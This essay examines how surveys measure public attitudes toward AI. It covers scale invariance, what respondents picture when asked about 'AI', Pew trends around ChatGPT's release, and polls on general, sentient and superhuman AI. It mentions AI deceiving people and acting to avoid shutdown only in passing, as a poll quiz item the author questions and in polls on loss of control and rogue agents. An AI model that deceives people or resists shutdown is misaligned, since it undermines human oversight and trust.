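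The published averages for ATTARI-12 do not establish that Americans like AI more than Chinese or German people do. The American sample scored 3.66, the Chinese students 3.58 and the German students 3.51, but the Americans were paid online workers with an average age of 40, while the others were undergraduates. The statements also formed different factors in the United States and China, and these studies did not test whether the intercepts match.

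A test across ChatGPT's release would matter most for claims about changing attitudes, and it is just as hard to find. It would need answers to identical statements from before and after November 2022. Early answers to the GAAIS exist, since the scale dates from 2020. A scalar test could show whether respondents' new picture of AI had changed some answers more than others, for instance those about happiness more than those about spying. If the new picture had made every answer more favourable, the result would look like a change in attitude.

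### A scale that names the application

In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) instead told respondents which use of AI to judge. Each statement has gaps for a researcher to fill. In one version, respondents rate how threatening they find computer applications of AI that "recommend a medical treatment", and another version is about hiring applicants. The twelve statements cover four things that AI can do: recognise something, predict how it will develop, recommend an action, or decide on one.

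In autumn 2019, 891 members of a German online panel read a short explanation of AI and then rated its use in lending, hiring or medicine, assigned at random. The table gives average ratings, from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening).

| What the AI does | Lending | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
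| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People found AI that predicts an applicant's performance far more threatening than AI that predicts the course of a disease. The groups were randomly assigned, so differences in their general attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain this. The panel was highly educated and not representative of Germany, so the averages are weak evidence of how threatening Germans in general find these uses.

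Attitudes depend on the AI's role within a domain as well as on the domain itself, and the role matters even more in medicine. Respondents were relaxed about software that detects a disease and worried about software that decides on the treatment. Alpha did not reflect this difference. It was 0.91 over all twelve medical statements, although the ratings of the four functions formed four distinct factors and their averages were up to two points apart.

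The three versions narrowly passed the metric test (p = 0.052) but failed the scalar one (p = 0.008), mainly because of the statement about AI that would "preset" an action, such as granting a loan. When Kieslich and colleagues let that statement's intercept differ between domains, the remaining intercepts were close enough to equal for them to compare the averages.

That result also illustrates the blind spot in the worked example. The groups were deliberately asked about different applications, yet only one of the twelve statements had to be treated as an exception, and the gaps of more than a point appeared as differences in perceived threat. That is correct for this scale, which is meant to measure threat in a named domain. But if respondents to a general scale had pictured hiring software in one country and medical software in another without saying so, the same statistics would make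 the first country look more afraid of AI.

### The same problem with robots

Some scales combine questions about different technologies. Kieslich and colleagues criticise a measure of fear that other researchers built from four questions in an American survey. Two of the questions are about robots and two are about artificial intelligence. One is specifically about jobs, while another is worded only as "artificial intelligence". A respondent may well picture a factory arm for one answer and a chatbot for the next.

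Robot researchers had faced this problem years earlier. In the 2000s, the Japanese researcher Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed a 14-item scale of negative attitudes towards robots. Because "robot" can mean anything from a toy dog to a machine that looks human, they also wrote a separate questionnaire on what people assume a robot is. It covers how independently the robot acts, whether it has feelings, how it relates to people and what work it does, with separate questions about humanoid and animal-like robots.

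*What people assume about humanoid and animal-type robots* (2008) compared university students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. Students in all three countries tended to expect humanoid robots to do practical jobs and animal-like ones to serve as pets or toys. But the Japanese students were more likely to credit humanoids with human characteristics and to expect them to communicate with people. Differences between the countries in attitudes to "humanoid robots" could therefore come partly from different ideas of what these robots do.

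Other researchers later replaced "robot" with "AI" in Nomura's attitude scale. The answers separated into attitudes to concrete uses of AI, to hypothetical uses, and to emotions and relationships with AI. People apparently judge AI they can see at work somewhat differently from AI they have to imagine. Researchers building AI scales have borrowed the attitude questions from this earlier research more readily than the questions about assumptions.

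### People with no picture at all

Some respondents have nothing to picture because they have not heard of AI. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, includes one question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and lets people answer that they have not heard of it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed 40,960 responses from 24 countries. Of the respondents, 47% were favourable, 35% were unfavourable, 12% had not heard of AI, and 5% did not know what to think. The rest gave no answer or did not get the question.

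The favourable share is thus 47% of everyone or 57% of those who gave a judgment, and the choice between them can change how countries rank. Flanders and Nungsari sort the 24 countries into three groups by their values. In the group they call religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), 66% of those who judged AI were favourable, compared with 61% in a secular group that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States. But excluding people who said "don't know" or gave no answer, about 18% of the first group had not heard of AI, compared with 6% of the second. Counting those who had not heard of AI lowers the favourable shares to roughly 54% and 57%, which puts the secular group ahead.

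Even the number of people who have not heard of AI is uncertain. Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody in that category, which may reflect how interviewers offered the option or how translators worded it. "Don't know" answers are also hard to interpret, because they can come from people who have never heard the term or from people who follow the subject closely and are torn. In one country, treating those answers as a failure to judge AI made a 32-point difference to the estimated share of people who could judge it.

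The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that people who have only a vague idea of AI fall back on their opinion of science. Across the 24 countries together, believing that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. But the link was weakest, and if anything slightly negative, in the religious-traditional group, which had the most people who had not heard of AI.

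Researchers can't test a single question for measurement invariance because they have no other statements to compare it with. Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the translations are equivalent. They also suggest that people with similar values may judge AI differently because they imagine different applications, which the survey did not ask about.

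## Attitudes before and after ChatGPT

Pew uses a single question to ask whether people are more excited or concerned about AI, so no invariance test can show whether it has measured the same thing in every year since 2021. This matters most for the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. The obvious interpretation, also given in the title of Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, is that Americans became more worried about AI.

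Answers could also change because respondents picture something different when they hear "AI". Suppose a woman thought of film recommendations in 2022, found them useful but a little creepy, and answered "equally". By 2023 the term makes her think of ChatGPT, which she has distrusted since she first heard of it, so she answers "more concerned", even though her opinion of film recommendations has not changed.

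Probably some respondents changed their view of the same thing, while others began to picture something different when asked about AI. The useful question is how much of the 14-point change came from each.

### Splitting a change into two parts

In the formula for a survey total, the share of respondents who picture each kind of system (s) and the percentage of them who are concerned (a) can both change between two surveys. The change in the total is the sum of two parts:

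Part due to the referent mix = sum of (change in s × average a)

Part due to changed views = sum of (average s × change in a)

The averages are over the two surveys, and the sums are over every kind of system. Demographers use the same method to separate changes in a country's death rate into the effect of an ageing population and the effect of worsening health.

In the invented figures below, every respondent pictures either film recommendations or chatbots.

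| Invented survey | Picture recommendations | Of these, concerned | Picture chatbots | Of these, concerned | Total concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| After, if nobody changes their mind | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| After, if people also warm to chatbots | 40% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

If nobody changes their mind about either system, total concern still rises by 12 points, because more people now have chatbots in mind. In the last row, some people have become less concerned about chatbots and nobody has become more concerned about either system, yet total concern rises from 36% to 42%. By the formulas, the new referent mix adds 10 points (−0.40 × 30 + 0.40 × 55) and the warmer view of chatbots subtracts 4 (0.40 × −10). A newspaper would probably report the six-point rise as growing public worry about AI.

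The split is accurate only if the people who change what they picture have typical views. If mostly relaxed people stop thinking of recommendations, the group that still thinks of them becomes more concerned on average, and the formula counts this as a change of view even though nobody's view has changed. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to ask the same people twice what they picture and what they think of each kind of system. No survey that spans ChatGPT's release seems to have done this.

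A system can also change while keeping its name. Someone who pictured a chatbot in 2021 probably thought of a chat box on a bank's website that misunderstood simple questions. If she pictured ChatGPT in 2023, a researcher with one category for chatbots would say that her referent was the same and her view had changed, while a researcher with two categories would say that her referent had changed. I don't think either is wrong, but they would publish different splits between changed referents and changed views from the same data.

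### Pew's six surveys

Pew Research Center publishes its six surveys as a single trend, although respondents did not all read the same words.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Name in the question | Definition of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | "artificial intelligence computer programs" | In the question |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | One question earlier |
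| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | One question earlier |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | One question earlier |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | One question earlier |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | None published |

In 2021, Pew Research Center (2022) began its attitude question with a short explanation of AI as something that learns human tasks. In December 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) shortened the name to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and moved the explanation to the preceding question, which asked how much people had heard about AI. In summer 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) repeated the explanation and both questions exactly, in the same order. The explanation stayed until 2025. In February 2026, Pew Research Center dropped it from the question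 on how much people had heard. The published questions for June 2026 don't include it either, so respondents that month probably answered without it.

The wording therefore changed only between surveys with similar results. The 14-point jump came between two surveys with identical wording, so wording can't explain it. A change in who answered is also an unlikely cause, because both samples came from Pew's standing panel and most of the people sampled responded. Kennedy and colleagues report that 11,004 of the 12,448 people sampled took part in December, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023) gives 11,201 of 12,932 for the summer. Many people probably answered both times.

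Periods when concern barely changed are harder to interpret. Concern may have stayed at 37% to 38% between 2021 and 2022 because neither the new wording nor ChatGPT made any difference, or because they had opposite effects. The word "programs" probably kept some people from picturing a robot in 2021. The share who were more excited, however, fell by three points, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

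Roser compares 2021 with 2026 and finds that the ratio of concerned to excited Americans grew from about 2:1 to more than 5:1. He mentions the difference in wording in a note. If he had started from December 2022 instead, the first ratio would have been 2.5:1, so his conclusion would still hold.

The December survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and concern had barely moved. The release alone evidently didn't alarm the public, at least not right away. Many respondents had probably never heard of ChatGPT, since 27% of adults still knew nothing about it the following July. Concern rose during the seven months or so after the December survey.

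As the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points, the "equally" share fell by ten and the "more excited" share by five. Someone who was evenly torn in December needed only a slight change of view to choose "more concerned" by summer, so the rise could have happened without anyone going from enthusiasm to dread.

### How much a change of picture could explain

Suppose nobody changed their view of any system, but some people began picturing a different kind of AI. The share of people more concerned than excited would then rise by the share who switched multiplied by the difference in concern between the two pictures. If 30% switched, a 14-point rise would require a difference of about 47 points (14 ÷ 0.30). For example, 20% of people with the old picture in mind might be more concerned than excited, compared with 67% of those with the new one.

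Thirty per cent is a generous guess for the share of people who switched to picturing chatbots. Even in 2026, only 29% of Americans named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, and some of them must have thought of chatbots before ChatGPT. The difference would have to be 70 points if only 20% switched, but 28 points would be enough if half the country did.

Pew's 2021 survey gives some idea of whether such differences exist. Pew asked respondents how they would feel, from very excited to very concerned, about programs that could do six things.

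| What the program could do | Somewhat or very concerned, November 2021 |
|---|---|
| Perform household chores | 19% |
| Perform repetitive workplace tasks | 26% |
| Diagnose medical problems | 35% |
| Handle customer service calls | 47% |
| Know people's thoughts and behaviours | 75% |
| Make important life decisions for people | 75% |

A 47-point difference requires a switch from picturing a welcome helper to picturing a mind reader or a machine that runs people's lives. The item on the list closest to a chatbot is the program that handles customer service calls. If 30% of Americans had switched from picturing a household helper to picturing the customer service program, concern would have risen by about eight points (0.30 × 28), a little over half of the actual rise.

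A second list suggests the same conclusion. In summer 2023, Pew Research Center asked whether AI was doing more to help or hurt in eight areas. The share who answered "hurt" ranged from 15% for finding products online to 53% for keeping personal information private. If 30% of respondents switched from picturing the first use to picturing the second, the "hurt" share would rise by about 11 points. Both comparisons are rough, because the answer options differed from those of the main question and the lists cover uses of AI rather than kinds of system.

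These figures also depend on the assumption that people switched to picturing something they disliked more. Someone who used to picture the Terminator and now pictures ChatGPT has presumably become less concerned. Since switches in opposite directions partly cancel out, the net effect was probably smaller than the figures suggest. Changes in what people pictured may well account for several points of the rise, but probably not all of it.

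The same arithmetic applies to whether people think about individuals or society when they picture an AI system. In Second Raven's 2025 survey, negative answers were 29 points more common among people who considered AI's effects on society than among those who thought only of individuals. If that difference held for Pew's question in 2023, about 48% of Americans would have had to switch from thinking only of individuals to considering society to raise concern by 14 points. That is a large shift for eight months, though less far-fetched than a 47-point difference between two pictures.

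The trend after 2023 also fits poorly with the idea that picturing chatbots makes people much more concerned. In July 2023, 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, and in February 2026, 44% said they used it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48% over roughly the same period. Chatbots must have come to mind for more and more people, yet concern stayed between 50% and 52%. Perhaps most of the shift to picturing chatbots had happened by summer 2023, or perhaps new users' warmer feelings offset its effect.

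Opinions about AI can change even when an overall measure stays nearly flat. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose by one percentage point.

### Seven decisions in Switzerland

Researchers can be more certain of what people picture if they ask about particular uses of AI. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) did this in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release, in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, using quotas and weights to match the population.

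Respondents considered seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants for interview, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and how much of the decision a human should keep. The table averages the answers across all seven decisions and leaves out the few people who said they didn't know.

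| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **If an AI system decided** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| **Best way to decide** | | |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
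| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Baumann and colleagues emphasise the rise in "not acceptable at all". That rise somewhat overstates the overall shift, because "rather unacceptable" became less common. Together, the two unfavourable answers rose by about five points, from 47% to 52%. The share of answers favouring humans deciding alone rose more, by 7.5 points, but two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI.

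The paper is inconsistent about how many of the seven decisions showed a significant fall in acceptance. The caption of its main chart gives four, but the text cites the same chart and gives five. Four is the safer figure, because five is also the number of decisions for which people wanted significantly more human control, and the text may give that count by mistake.

With these questions, respondents are much less likely to have different things in mind. Someone who reads about granting a loan based on a person's credit history is unlikely to answer about a robot vacuum cleaner. The task, the data and the person affected were the same in both years. Both surveys also began with the same primer, which told people to think of AI already in use and its obvious further developments.

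Respondents still have to imagine the system that makes the decision. A respondent may have pictured a formula that turns income and missed payments into a score in 2022, and ChatGPT reading the application and making up a missed payment in 2023. She could object to the chatbot but not to the formula. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in acceptance may partly reflect new ideas of what AI is, and that they can't be sure their primer gave all respondents the same idea of it.

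She may also have still pictured the formula but trusted it less, because stories about chatbots' mistakes convinced her that computers are unreliable in general. Her view of loan software would then have really changed, even if she had learned nothing about it. The Swiss data can't show whether this happened or she simply pictured something else.

Attitudes changed more in some groups than in others. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide whether to stop a therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while among German speakers it rose from 28% to 32%. The French-speaking sample was smaller, so the 26-point jump is probably exaggerated. On diagnosis, women's average acceptance fell from 2.57 to 2.32 on a five-point scale and men's from 2.94 to 2.80. Average acceptance also fell among people with only a general education (2.68 to 2.40) but hardly changed among university graduates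 (2.97 to 2.92).

ChatGPT was the same product in Geneva and Zurich, so its abilities alone don't explain the gap between the language regions. Baumann and colleagues suspect that French- and German-language media presented AI differently, although they did not analyse the coverage. Different coverage could have led the two groups to picture AI differently, or to picture the same thing but judge it differently.

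### Other series that span the release

Pew also used matching wording in November 2021 and August 2024 to ask how well "the people who design artificial intelligence computer programs" take the experiences and views of six groups into account. Pew Research Center (2025) found lower ratings for every group in the later survey. For example, the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well" fell from 51% to 42% when the question was about men, from 36% to 27% for women, from 48% to 41% for white adults and from 25% to 19% for Black adults.

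Around four in ten respondents were not sure in each year, so the fall doesn't simply come from undecided people making up their minds. Because the question is about designers, respondents were less likely to have pictured robots from films. The result is some of the better evidence that Americans soured on AI, or at least on the people who make it. Still, a respondent might have thought of Facebook's programmers in 2021 and OpenAI's in 2024.

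How often people thought they encountered AI changed little at first. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), a US poll from that May, found that adults' knowledge of AI and their perceived daily contact with it were much the same as two years earlier. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 27% in August 2024. If ChatGPT had replaced everything else in people's idea of AI, reported contact might have fallen much further, because some people would presumably have stopped counting film recommendations. However, new ChatGPT users would have pushed the figure up at the same time.

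In the UK, what people picture when they think of AI and how they feel about it seem to have changed together. In the British government's surveys asking for one word about AI, "robot" became a less common answer between 2022 and 2024, while "scary" and "worried" became more common. But "robot" had fallen by only about three percentage points by August 2023. That does not support the idea that 30% of people changed what they pictured, although a question about feelings is a poor way to count such people.

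Twitter posts about AI changed in subject after ChatGPT's release, but not in tone. For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) took a random tenth of all posts from May 2020 to April 2023 and kept the English ones tagged #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. The number of people posting them was steady until about December 2022, then rose quickly. Excluding the names of AI tools, the most typical words before the release included "data", "technology" and "machine". Afterwards they included "openai" and "gpt", as well as "memecoins" and "binance", from cryptocurrency.

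The researchers had a language model score each post from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Average scores rose briefly in late 2021 and early 2023, mainly because of posts about cryptocurrency, but showed no lasting trend. The researchers also tracked a separate group of 3,000 users from 60 days before each user first mentioned a generative AI tool to 60 days after. Users posted more about AI after that first mention, but their posts about it were no more positive or negative than before.

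This is the clearest sign that ChatGPT changed what people meant when they talked about AI, and it came without the growing negativity that Pew found. But people who tag their posts #AI are often promoting something, so their posts are a poor guide to public opinion. The data also end in April 2023, so Twitter users may have become more negative later that spring.

### What else happened in those eight months

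News coverage is the most popular explanation for the rise in concern. In Switzerland, Baumann and colleagues found that the share of news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled. But how much people had heard about AI can't explain the rise in the United States. In December 2022, 31% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard only a little. By the following summer, the share who had heard a lot had grown by seven percentage points. That change alone would have lowered total concern by about a point.

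The rise came instead from growing concern within each group. Pew Research Center reports an increase of 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and 19 points among those who had heard a little. If the news caused this, its content must have mattered more than its reach. People also moved between the groups during those months, so neither figure measures change in the same individuals.

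Direct use of ChatGPT is a weak explanation for the rise in concern, because only 18% of American adults had ever used it by July 2023. For use of ChatGPT to account for the whole rise, it would have had to move nearly four in five of those users from another answer to "more concerned". Concern also grew at least as much among people who had heard only a little about AI, who were presumably less likely to have tried ChatGPT.

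Public warnings and better models are harder to rule out as explanations, because both appeared between Pew's two surveys. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model, on 14 March 2023, and within weeks there was a public call to pause training of such systems. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Monthly data with the same wording could help separate these explanations, since a jump in January would point to ChatGPT itself and one in June to the extinction statement.

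People's reasons for worrying offer a few hints. In 2021, Pew asked the 37% who were more concerned than excited for their main reason. In June 2025, it put a similar question to those in half of its sample who rated AI's risks for society high or very high, as 57% of adults did (Pew Research Center, 2025).

| Main reason | More concerned than excited, 2021 | Consider the risks high, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
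| Job loss | 19% | 9% |
| Privacy and security (including surveillance and hacking in 2021) | 16% | 3% |
| AI becoming too powerful or taking over | 8% | 9% |
| People misusing AI | 8% | 11% |
| People relying on AI too much (including laziness in 2025) | 7% | 22% |
| Difficulty telling what is real | No category | 11% |

Fear of a takeover did not grow much as a share of these answers. Because the 2025 group was larger, this fear rose from about 3% of all adults to 5%, or to nearly 10% if we include people who said that nobody controls AI. Worry about dependence and laziness grew more, from about 3% of adults to 13%. The extinction warnings therefore probably don't account for most of today's concern, though they may have mattered more in 2023. The questions and the coding differed between the two years, so small differences in the table mean little.

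The newer worries seem to be about ChatGPT and generated images, while the older ones seem to be more about cameras and factory machines. In February 2026, 71% still expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but people now seem less likely to think of privacy first. A change in what people picture as AI would explain that well, but so would years of stories about students who let a chatbot write their essays. Pew did not ask either group which kind of AI they had in mind.

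## Questions about AI systems that do not yet exist

A respondent who hears "AI" can think of a real product. That is harder when pollsters ask about superintelligence (AI that would outdo the best humans at nearly every mental task), general AI (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can), or sentient AI (AI that would have experiences such as pleasure and pain). Most people have never encountered anything they would call by these names, so they have to rely on the question's description, on fiction, or on a familiar system that they imagine as more powerful.

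*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who can "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate day and night. He is extrapolating from a machine that already exists. The influence of fiction is harder to trace. Few Americans name robots or science fiction as their first association with AI, but a question about machines that threaten humanity is presumably more likely to bring the Terminator to mind than a question about daily life.

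### Better than the median human

In a 2018 survey published by the research centre GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe asked the same 2,000 Americans about developing AI and about developing "high-level machine intelligence". Before the question on AI, respondents read a definition and five current applications, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis (GovAI, *General attitudes toward AI*). The question on high-level machine intelligence described machines that would do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task", including asking the kind of subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask (GovAI, *High-level machine intelligence*).

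On average, the public was slightly favourable towards AI but neutral about high-level machine intelligence. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports average support of about 0.25 for AI and 0.01 for high-level machine intelligence, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. 31% of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% didn't know.

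The drop is small, and the machines' greater power may not fully explain it. Respondents had just seen useful applications when they judged AI, but the travel agent was their only example when they judged the stronger machines. The description was also vague. "Almost all" economically relevant tasks would include plumbing and nursing, which require a body, yet the example of a travel agent's questions suggests a chatbot. Respondents also had to guess who would own the machines and whether anyone could switch them off.

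The two answers correlated at 0.61, nearly as strongly as the answers Annenberg's panel gave to one question months apart (0.64). But Zhang and Dafoe asked both their questions in a single survey, so the correlation should have been stronger if the two questions meant the same thing to respondents. Many people therefore seem to have started from their view of present-day AI and adjusted it, though not all in the same direction. Among people with equal support for AI, those aged 73 and over were more favourable to high-level machine intelligence than the youngest group, and college graduates were less favourable than people with a high school education or less.

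Forecasts of when the machines would arrive suggest that the exact description may not matter much. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. In a 2017 pilot with a different sample, Zhang and Dafoe had asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", and the median was a 44% chance by 2027. Both forecasts were much more optimistic than those of AI researchers at the time. Zhang and Dafoe took the similarity as a sign that the definition did not cause the gap between respondents and experts. The similarity could equally mean that respondents skim the definition and answer about very clever computers in general.

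### General AI in 2021 and 2023

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, compared American adults' responses to three statements before and after ChatGPT's release. The statements were about whether artificial general intelligence is possible to build, whether anyone should build it, and whether it should have the same rights as a human being. *What does the American public really think of AI?*, a summary from their university, describes it as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Nearly 500 people responded in March 2021, and a different group of nearly 500 responded in April 2023.

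In 2023 respondents agreed more strongly that general AI was possible and disagreed more strongly with giving it equal rights. Support for building it was weak in both years and did not change significantly.

Jones and Skiena recruited their first group through Google Surveys in 2021, but Google closed that service in late 2022, so they recruited the second through Prolific (*What does the American public really think of AI?*, 2024). Such a change can affect the results. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions in late 2024 to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from panels coordinated by Ipsos, which they matched more closely to the population. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, and more of them thought that sentient AI was possible (41%,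 against 35%).

A switch to Prolific might therefore shift answers in the same direction as both changes that Jones and Skiena found, even if nobody in the country had changed their mind. The comparison is only suggestive, since it involved sentient AI and did not include Google Surveys. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, so public support for building general AI could have fallen even though the measured result stayed flat.

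Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024 with the 2023 method, which would have removed the problem, but no published results from that wave are easy to find. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a newer series that collects answers daily. It tracks support for the further development of AI as a whole, so it can't extend the trend for general AI.

### Sentient AI

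The comparison of Prolific and Ipsos was part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation. AIMS surveyed about 3,500 American adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. The third main wave took place in 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another in 2025 but gives no results from it.

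Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed. They exclude those who chose "no opinion", so the share of all adults who favour a ban is lower. Most other answers changed little. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five. The measures that rose included moral concern for AI and the tendency to see it as having a mind.

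Respondents may picture different things when asked about sentient AI, even when the totals are stable. Several AIMS questions refer to "robots/AIs", which could suggest either a metal body or a program on a phone. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 17% said sentient AIs already exist and another 38% were not sure. A person who believes ChatGPT has feelings may understand a ban on developing sentient AI as a ban on chatbots, while someone who pictures an android in the distant future gives up nothing by supporting it. Respondents recruited through Prolific were more than twice as likely as those in the Ipsos sample to have had a conversation with an AI or robot, and fewer of them (11%) thought sentient AI exists.

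The description of an AI can strongly influence how respondents answer such questions. A respondent who accepts that a being can suffer has an obvious reason to say it deserves respect, whatever it looks like. In AIMS, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them.

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports an experiment that varied the descriptions of AI and robots that participants read. Participants opposed most rights for the machines, except protection from cruel treatment. Whether the description called the machine an AI or a robot made no detectable difference. Describing it as completely autonomous made people more open to rights by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a tiny effect for such a large change in what the machine could do.

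### Superintelligence

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, which gave the most detailed description of future AI. It told respondents that "expert-level AI" would match skilled professionals and pursue complex goals by itself. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as designing better AI systems and outmanoeuvring human organisations. Respondents also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and they rated lists of benefits and risks.

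*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports that 57% of adults opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions. This included 17% who said never and 40% who said not until it is proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% were opposed, including 30% who said never. Describing the AI as superhuman rather than expert-level thus nearly doubled the share who said never but raised total opposition by only seven points.

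The description of superhuman AI included the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected such a quick transition. They evidently combined the text with their own ideas, so even half a page of description doesn't make everyone picture the same thing.

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do.

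| Rated as a good reason | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop expert-level AI: curing diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Not to develop expert-level AI: mass unemployment | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Not to develop superhuman AI: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Not to develop superhuman AI: potential human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |

Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI see its risks more clearly. But the quiz treated "AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down" as a correct answer. Someone who suspects AI of both would score higher and would also be more likely to worry about losing control of it, whether or not they knew much else. Low scorers were less impressed by both the benefits and the risks, as one might expect of people with only a vague idea of what they are judging.

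Shorter questions give very different figures. In a May 2024 poll by Public First, a research firm, 23% of Americans thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. Many of those 44% must have formed an opinion during the interview. In an earlier poll of voters, described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, and 21% didn't know. The article treats superintelligence and general AI as the same thing, so its readers may understandably do the same.

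That 63% is about twice the 30% who said "never" to superhuman AI in 2025. The different answer options may explain much of the gap, because people who could only agree or disagree with prevention had no option to ask for proof of safety first.

### Threats to human survival

In September 2026, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, several pollsters asked Americans about the risk that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

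"Future AI systems" could mean next year's chatbot or a machine from the next century, and "could potentially" limits the question to whether a threat is possible. That summer, 22% of respondents in YouGov (2026) agreed with a much stronger statement, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The two results are compatible, since a person can worry about a disaster without expecting it to happen.

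Quinnipiac's question also didn't specify whether the threat comes from machines or from people who use them. In a follow-up, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The headline figure of 73% therefore probably includes many people who were thinking of humans misusing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans were still worried when asked specifically about AI models acting on their own to harm people. However, that question didn't specify the harm, which could range from a bad medical answer to a massacre.

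About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion on whether to be concerned, but 12% had no opinion on who would do the harm, so at least some people are worried without having decided what they are worried about.

### Guesses or a wish for caution

The people behind all these figures may be guessing about something undefined. AIMS supports this reading, since the public expected sentient AI, human-like AI, general AI and superintelligence all to arrive within two to five years, as though they were much the same thing. If so, a new film or a different example in the question could change the results, and a figure like 73% would mean little.

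The other reading is that people want caution with any powerful technology they don't control, even without a detailed picture of it. In a 2025 Gallup survey that described no future system, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

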